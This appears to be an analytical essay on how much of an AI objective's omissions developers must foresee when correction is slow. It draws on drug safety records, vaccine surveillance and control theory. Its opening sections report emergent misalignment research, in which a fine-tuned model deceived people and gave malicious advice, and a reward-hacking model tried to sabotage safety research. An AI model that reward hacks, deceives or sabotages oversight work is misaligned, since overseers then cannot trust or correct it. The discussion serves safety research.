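Asking people for a prediction before they can know the result avoids *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know what happened to believe they would have predicted it.

In 2025 Owain Evans, who directs the AI safety non-profit TruthfulAI, and colleagues reported that a small amount of narrow training can make a model behave badly much more widely. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, deceived people and praised the Nazis, none of which was in the training data. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that he and his colleagues ran a small survey of people who had not heard the result, and that the respondents did not expect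 it. He also says he knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper by other researchers, says that the experts surveyed found the result highly unexpected.

When the result came out, some people on Twitter said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the episode, says that most of them were misreporting what they had previously thought. That is plausible, but the survey cannot prove it about anyone in particular, because the people on Twitter may not have been among those surveyed and nobody had recorded their expectations. Still, the episode is a good reason to distrust estimates of foreseeability that come from asking experts about failures they have already heard of.

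Later experiments linked this finding more closely to incomplete objectives. Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which had a flaw that let the model score well by cheating. The reward did not distinguish cheating from solving the task. The model learned to cheat and also developed bad behaviour unrelated to the coding tasks. When researchers used it on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work. Anyone who knew about reward hacking could have foreseen the cheating, but the sabotage was much harder to foresee. People can therefore predict an omission and still badly underestimate the damage $D$ it will do, which would make a precaution look less worthwhile than it is.

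New results can also quickly change what is foreseeable. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to help with any request, however harmful, so that staff could measure dangerous abilities. Some of these models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended. Before the 2025 result, someone training such a model would have needed a remarkable guess to look for these tendencies, but afterwards it was natural to check for them.

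One surprising result cannot show how often omissions could have been foreseen, especially since researchers have the most reason to run this kind of survey when they expect to surprise people. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) covers many predictions. In it, 25 human experts predicted which of two research ideas would work better. On ideas in natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained for the task and connected to a paper search tool was right 64.4 percent of the time. It was also right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about.

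The gap between the experts and the system shows that people can fail to foresee what was foreseeable. The existing literature contained enough information to do better than chance, but the experts did not manage to use it. However, someone could be bad at judging which method will win on a benchmark and still be good at noticing that a reward leaves something out.

Practitioners' reports are more directly relevant but harder to turn into a rate. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) cites a 2019 survey on fairness problems among people who build machine-learning systems. More than half said they had discovered serious issues only after deploying a system. Because this is a share of respondents, it doesn't measure what share of problems were found late. A team that found 19 of its 20 serious problems before release would answer yes, and so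 would a team that found all 20 afterwards.

Feffer and colleagues also list failures that closely resemble earlier ones. YouTube's recommender suggested violent and inappropriate videos to children in 2017, and in 2021 TikTok's recommended videos of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to young users. Microsoft's chatbot repeated hate speech in 2016, and a South Korean company's chatbot used offensive language towards gay and disabled people in 2020. In each pair, the second developer could have foreseen the kind of failure, if not its details. TikTok could have tested what its recommender would show a child without predicting the blackout challenge itself. Feffer and colleagues blame developers' ignorance of past incidents. That may be right, although a company can also know about a competitor's failure and decide that preventing its own would cost too much.

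### Safety problems found after a drug's approval

Medicine has better records, because regulators require tests before a drug goes on sale and monitor its effects afterwards. But the tests are small. The main trials of drugs approved in Canada between 2012 and 2022 enrolled a median of 457 patients (Lexchin, 2025, *Risk management plans and drug safety in Canada*). By the $3/n$ rule, a side effect that none of 457 patients had could still affect up to about one patient in 150.

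Regulators find many drug safety problems after approval. Of the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010, 30.8 percent had a safety event within ten years, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication, as the journalist Janet Fricker reported for ecancer. The first event came after a median of 4.2 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* gives a far higher figure, 36 of 52 drugs, for cancer drugs approved by a faster route between 2011 and 2020. Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. Thirty-three of the 52 drugs had received new text under "warnings and precautions", which the older study did not count. At most 12 had an event of the kinds it did count.

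Neither figure shows how many of the problems someone had foreseen. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) comes much closer. Since 2013, companies applying to sell a new drug in Japan have had to submit a risk management plan. The plan separates *identified* risks, which good evidence supports, from *potential* risks, which are suspected but not yet confirmed. The study compared the first plans for 38 drugs approved in fiscal year 2014 with the plans in force eight years later.

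In those eight years, companies and regulators confirmed 43 more important risks. The original plans had listed 14 of these as potential risks, so 33 percent had been foreseen. Including the 155 risks already identified at approval raises the share to 85 percent, because 169 of the final 198 were known or suspected at that point. The 85 percent figure measures how complete the original list was. The 33 percent figure is more relevant to AI developers who want to know what their tests will miss, because it measures how well people anticipated risks that the trials had not established.

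The plans also give some idea of how many warnings come true. Of the 119 potential risks on the original lists, 12 percent were reclassified as identified risks within eight years, and the other 105 were still listed as potential. Ishiguro and colleagues could not say how many were false alarms, partly because Japan has no standard for removing a risk and partly because most follow-up studies there have no control group. Wildavsky's complaint that people rarely know how likely a possible harm is seems to apply even after eight years of follow-up.

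When a drug gained a further approval, usually for another disease or at another dose, an average of 2.73 safety concerns were added to its plan, compared with 0.48 for other drugs. Some of the difference is probably because companies had more occasions to revise the plans, but wider use also exposes more patients, and different kinds of patients, to the drug. ChatGPT also gained new uses after its release, but OpenAI did not have to apply for approval of them.

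Two studies found very different rates at which animal tests had revealed drugs' harmful effects in advance. Olson (2000) collected 221 harmful effects that 12 companies had seen in people while developing 150 compounds. Animal tests had shown harm to the same organ in 71 percent of cases. *The ability of animal studies to detect serious post marketing adverse events* (van Meer, Kooijman and colleagues, 2012) examined 93 serious reactions to 43 drugs already on sale. Animal studies had identified only 19 percent of these reactions.

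These results conflict less than they appear to. Companies often abandon compounds that look dangerous in animals or early human trials, so the reactions that appear after a drug goes on sale are disproportionately ones that earlier tests missed. The same selection affects any attempt to judge red-teaming by the incidents that follow a release, because a method could catch most faults and still have caught hardly any of those that reached the public.

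Medicine's 33 percent should not be used as an estimate for AI. An AI developer can replay a million conversations before release, far more than 457 patients, and should find common faults more reliably. But a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, while developers may change a model every few months. Doctors also know how to recognize and report liver damage, but AI's social harms may be neither foreseen nor counted.

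AI developers could adopt medicine's record-keeping more easily than they could match its results. Ishiguro and colleagues could measure how often companies had foreseen harms only because the companies' lists were public before the harms appeared, and because a private firm had kept old versions that the regulator's website no longer shows. Canada has similar plans but no such record. Lexchin found that 381 of 385 newly approved drugs had a plan, but for 301 of them the regulator's published decision said only that it had reviewed the plan and found it acceptable. Similarly, OpenAI's discussions of sycophancy were not public until the company described them after the failure.

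Such records also need careful dates. Among incidents for which the AI incident databases give both the date the harm began and the date of the record, the record comes a median of 117 days later. When Allmendinger and colleagues dated every incident by its record instead, another 106 appeared to have had a warning beforehand, but the companies had issued those warnings after the harm began.

### Noticing what a list leaves out

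A list of predicted harms also affects the people who read it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use it to judge how likely a failure is and where it would come from.

Their best-known experiment concerned a car that will not start. One group saw a tree diagram with branches for the battery, the fuel system and other causes, plus one for "all other problems", and estimated what share of failures belonged to each. They gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without three of the branches, to which the first group had assigned 39 percent of failures. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they should have given "all other problems" about 46.8 percent, but they gave it 14 percent. They had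 largely overlooked the missing causes and spread most of the probability over the branches they could see.

A branch of the tree also seemed more important when the researchers split it into two, although adding detail had little effect. A risk register with five entries for cyberattacks and one for harm to society could therefore make cyberattacks look like the larger danger just because they have more entries.

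The effect could be weaker or stronger for AI than it was for cars. The people who tried RiskLens did notice gaps in it, perhaps because they were applying it to real products and knew what those products needed. But everyone in the car experiment knew roughly what makes a car start, and the researchers had a full tree to compare with the shortened one. Nobody has a full tree for a recommender's effects on a community. Reviewers who read the developer's list of risks first may struggle to think of others, so it would be sensible to have them write their own list before seeing it.

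## Whether foresight can make up for slow correction

Developers who cannot correct an objective quickly can try to compensate by foreseeing more of its omissions. The share they need to foresee depends on how slow the correction is and how the harm develops in the meantime. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, but simple examples with made-up numbers show how the required share changes with them.

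### The share that developers must foresee

Suppose an objective has many omissions, each of which does harm at the same constant rate until a fix works. Call the longest correction delay that people could accept, if they foresaw nothing, the *tolerable delay*. If the actual delay is $k$ times as long, waiting for every omission causes $k$ times the tolerable harm. If developers foresee and fix a share $f$ of the omissions before release, the remaining harm is $(1-f)k$ times the tolerable amount. They therefore need

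$$(1-f)\,k \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

Developers must foresee and fix 90 percent of the omissions when correction takes ten times as long as it should, and 99 percent when it takes a hundred times as long.

By the same formula, foresight can offset a delay up to $1/(1-f)$ times the tolerable one. Japanese drug companies had foreseen 33 percent of the important risks confirmed after approval, which would offset a delay only 1.5 times the tolerable one. Even the most generous figure from companies' filings, 71 percent, would offset only about 3.5 times the tolerable delay. A warning counts toward $f$ only if it is specific enough to act on and someone acts on it. A developer who foresees 90 percent of omissions but fixes only 90 percent of those has an $f$ of 81 percent, enough to offset about five times the tolerable delay.

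Harm that spreads is much less forgiving. Suppose its rate grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in each tolerable delay. The total harm after $k$ tolerable delays is then proportional to $e^k - 1$, and the required share becomes

$$f \ge 1 - \frac{e-1}{e^k-1}.$$

| Actual delay ÷ tolerable delay | Share required, constant harm | Share required, growing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 5 | 80% | 98.8% |
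| 10 | 90% | 99.992% |

If correction took ten times the tolerable delay, developers could miss only about one omission in 13,000. Few harms grow like this for long. A recommender, for example, eventually runs out of users to affect. If the growth stopped after three tolerable delays and the harm then continued at a constant rate, developers would need to foresee 98.9 percent of omissions, still far above any measured rate of foresight.

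If a harm is irreversible, it can't be corrected afterward, and missing one omission in the objective can be enough to cause it. Suppose an objective has 20 such omissions and developers have a 95 percent chance of foreseeing each, independently of the rest. The chance that they foresee all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, they would need a 99.7 percent chance of foreseeing each one. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, since one blind spot can hide several. That raises the chance of foreseeing all 20, up to 95 percent if the developers would either catch them all or miss them all, but it also means that developers who miss one omission are more likely to miss others.

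### One missing attribute under strong optimization

These calculations treat omissions as separate sources of harm, so fixing half of them removes half the harm. With a strong optimizer, harm may not fall in proportion to the omissions fixed. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving out a single attribute may be enough to cause disaster.

As an illustration, let utility be the sum of four attributes that all start at 0. Resources limit them so that

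$$e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4} \le 4,$$

and no attribute can fall below −10. The starting point is already the best possible state, with a utility of 0. An optimizer rewarded for only two of the attributes drives the other two to −10 and raises its own two to about 0.69 each, for a utility of about −18.6. If someone foresees one of the two omissions and adds it to the proxy, the optimizer ends at about −9.1. Foreseeing half the omissions has prevented about half the harm.

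Without the floor, partial foresight achieves nothing in the long run. The optimizer keeps pushing the last unmentioned attribute down for ever smaller gains, and the loss is unlimited whether the proxy leaves out one attribute or two. The path with one attribute missing looks like this:

| Unmentioned attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| −2 | 0.76 | −1.24 |
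| −5 | 0.858 | −4.14 |
| −10 | 0.863 | −9.14 |

Pushing the attribute from −5 to −10 lowers utility by five units and raises the proxy by only 0.005. A weaker optimizer, or one that ignored gains this small, would do less than half the damage with the same objective. Incomplete foresight is therefore much safer with a system that doesn't pursue very small gains.

The recommender was a less severe case. With only well-being left out, it would end at about 17.3, above its starting 16, because well-being could not fall below zero. But developers can hardly judge how far an attribute might fall if they have never thought of it.

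### Watching a variable before anyone can optimize it

Foresight can help even when nobody knows how to fix the objective. A company may expect its recommender to reduce well-being but have no measure of well-being good enough to use as a reward. It can still survey a few thousand users every week and investigate if their answers get worse. A rough measure that would be dangerous to optimize can work well as an alarm, as long as the system isn't trained to avoid triggering it.

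Suppose correction normally takes 30 days, and monitoring cuts this to 3 days for the 80 percent of omissions that somebody foresaw. The average delay falls to

$$0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 30 = 8.4 \text{ days}.$$

If harm accumulates at a constant rate, total harm falls by 72 percent even though no omission is prevented. The unforeseen fifth of omissions now accounts for 6 of the 8.4 days, so correcting the monitored omissions instantly would only lower the average to 6 days.

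Vaccine regulators in the United States adopted this kind of monitoring after two harmful delays. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts that Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine for infants, became available in late 1998. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it could cause intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. Later studies found that the risk was more than 20 times as high 3 to 14 days after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, although some researchers argue that its risk to the heart had been visible up to four years earlier.

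In 2005 the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network linking the records of several health plans, began checking new vaccines every week. Its staff chose which harms to watch for based on pre-approval trials, early reports and published concerns. In an earlier test on old records, the method picked out the Rotashield problem fairly easily. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the vaccine maker Pfizer, describes the method as established and its use as expanding.

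A combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shows how a general prediction can lead to a specific discovery. Researchers already knew that the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause seizures. That warning was too general to keep the combined vaccine off the market, but because of it the network watched for seizures after the new vaccine. It found that children who received the combined vaccine were twice as likely to have seizures as children who received the same protection in two separate injections. Nobody had expected that difference, and the official recommendations changed as a result.

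Planned monitoring also makes false alarms less disruptive. After a new meningitis vaccine was introduced in 2005, doctors reported a cluster of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. A monitoring network was already following the vaccine and saw no increase in cases, which was reassuring enough for vaccination to continue while researchers planned a larger study.

Monitoring for the right harm can still miss it if the test assumes the wrong size of effect. Davis explains that the network's original statistical test compared "no extra risk" with one particular increase. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20 percent and the staff had tested for a doubling, the data would fit "no extra risk" better and the system would report no problem. The network's statisticians replaced the test with one that estimates the size of the increase from the data. An AI developer who foresees the right harm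 but expects it to be larger than it is could make the same mistake.

Automated monitoring of AI models has similar limits. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that should sound when a model's average loss since monitoring began exceeds its normal level by a set tolerance. Somebody has to define the loss, so the alarm covers only what they thought to measure. Averaging also delays the alarm when a change comes late. If the tolerance is 0.02 and the loss jumps by 0.1 after 90 good days, the average would take about 22 more days to cross the threshold, even with perfect data. *WATCH* (2025) tests more broadly for changes in the conditions a model operates under, because unforeseen conditions can make it impossible to guarantee reliability in advance. It still treats finding the root cause as essential, since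 knowing that the data changed is not enough to know what to repair.

A fast alarm shortens only one stage of the delay before a harm is corrected. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarized the flags. A harm could trigger an alarm within minutes, but the alarm could then wait a long time for a person to review it. More sensitive monitors could catch more harms but would lengthen the queue, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) expects this trade-off to get harder as systems grow. It adds that no single organization can see every sign of harm, so someone other than the developer may need the alarm.

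Foresight can also shorten the later stages if people prepare a response along with the alarm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that automatic limits or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. *AIR* (2026) tests a version of this for AI agents. When one of its rules is triggered, the system checks whether an incident has occurred, contains it, repairs what it can and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. AIR measures the time for these steps against the agent's own running time, whereas ordinary computer security teams often take days to months to find and contain a breach. The two aren't directly comparable, because AIR's timing starts only once a rule is triggered and so leaves out incidents that no rule covers.

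### Feedforward and feedback

Control engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. A *feedback* controller measures the result and corrects the error. A *feedforward* controller measures an incoming disturbance and uses a model to cancel it before the result changes. A heating system with only an indoor thermostat responds only after the room cools, while one with an outdoor thermometer can turn up the heat as soon as the weather changes. Reactive revision resembles feedback, and anticipatory revision resembles feedforward.

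Foresight is worth more when correction is slow. Faanes and Skogestad (2003), in *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, cite a proof that even with a perfect model, the best feedforward controller can beat the best feedback controller only if the process has delays or similar obstacles, such as initially responding in the wrong direction. Prediction would therefore add nothing if correction were instant.

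They also work out how good the model has to be. Suppose the controller's action is really $\alpha$ times as strong as its model predicts, and the disturbance is $\beta$ times as strong. For constant errors like these, the fraction of the disturbance that remains is

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\right|.$$

If the action is a third stronger than expected and the disturbance a third weaker, $\alpha/\beta$ is 2. The controller then overshoots, leaving an error as large as the original in the opposite direction. If the estimates were even further off in these directions, doing nothing would be better. The short-video platform's sleep reminders, which backfired, correspond to a negative $\alpha$.

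Feedback is much less sensitive than feedforward to a wrong model, because it keeps responding to whatever error is left. According to the textbooks that Faanes and Skogestad survey, feedforward needs feedback in practice. Even an imperfect feedforward controller helps, because it removes part of the disturbance and so the feedback doesn't have to act as fast. For AI objectives, this suggests that a rough forecast can allow more time for correction even when it is too inaccurate to rely on alone.

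Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*, analyse the two together. Their system changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the controller's action and $w$ a disturbance. The controller sees the state only after a delay of $d$ steps but receives imperfect predictions of the disturbances. Yu and colleagues compare its cost with that of an ideal controller that knows every disturbance in advance.

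Without predictions, the result depends on whether deviations grow or fade when left alone. If they fade, the cost stays within a constant multiple of the ideal, however long the delay. If they grow, the bound on the cost rises exponentially with the delay. In the simplest one-dimensional cases, each extra step of delay multiplies the excess cost by $A^2$, so with $A = 1.2$, ten extra steps multiply it by about 38. The growing harm in the table above is the second kind. An omission whose effects die out when people stop using a product is closer to the first, so slow correction is much less dangerous.

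Predictions counteract delay. In a simulation where the controller had to trace a heart-shaped curve, each exact prediction cancelled one step of delay. Noisy predictions helped less, and using only the nearest few worked better than using them all. Yu and colleagues calculate how accurate a prediction must be to be worth using in a one-dimensional system without delay. If control normally leaves half of a deviation in place after each step, the prediction's error must be less than a third of the disturbance's size. A developer might similarly do better to act on a few reliable forecasts about the next release than on detailed guesses about systems several years away.

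The simulation overstates the value of foresight in one respect, because an exact prediction covers everything that will disturb the system at that moment. Foresight about what an objective omits is less complete. People may predict that a feed will narrow but not that it will make users lonelier. An experiment on steering is closer to this kind of partial foresight.

Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, asked people to follow a winding trail on a screen with a steering wheel. They could see the turns coming, but a motor also jolted the wheel without warning to simulate bumps. When people faced both, their error was roughly the sum of the errors from turns alone and bumps alone. The match was loose, with a correlation of 0.57, but it fits the theory, in which the delay that matters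 is the reaction time minus the advance warning. By the same subtraction, if fixing an AI objective takes 30 days and the warning comes 20 days before the harm starts, people are exposed to the harm for 10 days instead of 30.

With enough warning of the turns, the smallest achievable worst-case error is

$$\varepsilon\left(T + \frac{1}{2^{R_1}-1}\right) + \frac{1}{2^{R_2}-1}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the bumps relative to the turns, $T$ is the reaction delay, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how much information the rider's reflexes and planning can carry. The delay multiplies only the bumps. Looking further down the trail cannot reduce $\varepsilon T$, just as better forecasts of known omissions cannot reduce the harm from unknown ones. This term has the same form as $(1-f)k$, the unforeseen part multiplied by the delay. The result assumes that bumps and turns are independent and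 small enough for the rider to handle separately, but an optimizer may exploit another omission when one is repaired.

Combining fast and slow measurements can also work much better than using either alone. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (Stenberg, Li and colleagues, 2021) modelled controllers with a fast sensor that covered little, a slow sensor that covered a lot, or both. Controllers with only one sensor did poorly and often could not keep the system stable, while those with both did extremely well. A developer could likewise pair daily checks on a few foreseen variables with a broad survey every few months. The comparison is limited because the modelled controller is designed with knowledge of how the parts of its system affect one another, and nobody has that knowledge about a community.

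Even reactive correction needs some prediction when the information is old. Volkinshtein and Meir (2009) prove in *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* that, under general conditions, any controller that copes with delayed feedback must contain a model of how the system will respond. A platform that changes its recommender in response to last quarter's survey has to estimate what has happened to its users since, or it may correct a problem that has already changed.

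### When fixes fail or forecasts fall behind

The required shares above assume that every fix works and creates no new omission. Some evidence that fixes work is encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from the idea that a limited number of targeted adjustments may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeatedly retraining a reward model on all the human-style preferences collected so far narrowed the gap between that model and a "gold" reward that stood for what people wanted, though the improvement shrank with each round. The researchers could also measure the gap, which developers without a gold reward cannot do.

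Failed fixes raise the required share quickly. If a fix works with probability $q$ and creates an equally harmful, unforeseen omission with probability $r$, developers need

$$f \ge \frac{1 - 1/k}{q - r}.$$

Suppose 95 percent of fixes work and 10 percent create a new omission. If correction takes five times too long, 94 percent of omissions must be foreseen, compared with 80 percent if every fix worked and created no new omissions. If correction takes ten times too long, the formula gives 106 percent, so even perfect foresight would not be enough.

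Foreseen and missed harms may also differ in size. If all omissions were equally harmful, foreseeing 90 percent of them would offset a correction delay 10 times too long. If each missed omission is five times as harmful as a foreseen one, the same foresight prevents only 64 percent of the harm and offsets a delay 2.8 times too long. If each missed omission is only a fifth as harmful, it offsets a delay 46 times too long. Developers who look hardest for the worst dangers should end up nearer this last case. But harms that nobody is watching for can take longer to correct, and some of the worst may be the strangest and so the hardest to foresee, like the sabotage by Anthropic's reward-hacking model.

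Foresight also has to keep up with AI progress. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double about every four months. At that rate, systems would become eight times as capable between a company's annual revisions of its list of risks. If the speed at which systems could do harm rose in proportion, which nobody has shown, a correction delay that was twice the tolerable one in January would be 16 times too long a year later. The share of omissions the company must foresee would rise from 50 to 94 percent, even if it corrected them just as quickly as before. New uses also make forecasting harder. If developers foresee 90 percent of omissions in familiar uses and half of those in new ones, they foresee 86 percent overall when a tenth of omissions come from new uses, and 70 percent when half do. AI may improve forecasting at the same time, as it has for predicting research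 results, so the gap need not widen. But developers can't assume that they still foresee the same share of omissions as last year.

### How caution lowers the required share

A faster robot needs more frequent checks, and by the same rule, slowing the harm has the same effect as speeding up the correction. If general caution makes a system change unnamed variables at a fifth of its former speed, a correction that was ten times too slow is now only two times too slow. The required share drops from 90 to 50 percent for constant harm, and from 99.992 to 73 percent for growing harm. Releasing a system to fewer people at first can have a similar effect.

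Caution can also limit the damage. In the example with four attributes, a system that could push the unmentioned attribute no lower than −1 would end at a utility of about −0.4 instead of −9.1, even if nobody added anything to its objective. Caution helps with irreversible harms by reducing their number. If reversible actions could replace the dangerous ones for 15 of the 20 omissions, only five would still have to be foreseen, and the chance of foreseeing them all would be 77 percent, compared with 36 percent for all 20.

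These gains require the caution to cover variables that nobody has named, which no current method does reliably. Suppose it slows only half of the unforeseen omissions to a fifth of their speed. If harm is constant and correction is ten times too slow, developers would still have to foresee and fix 83 percent of the omissions, compared with 50 percent if the caution covered every unforeseen one.
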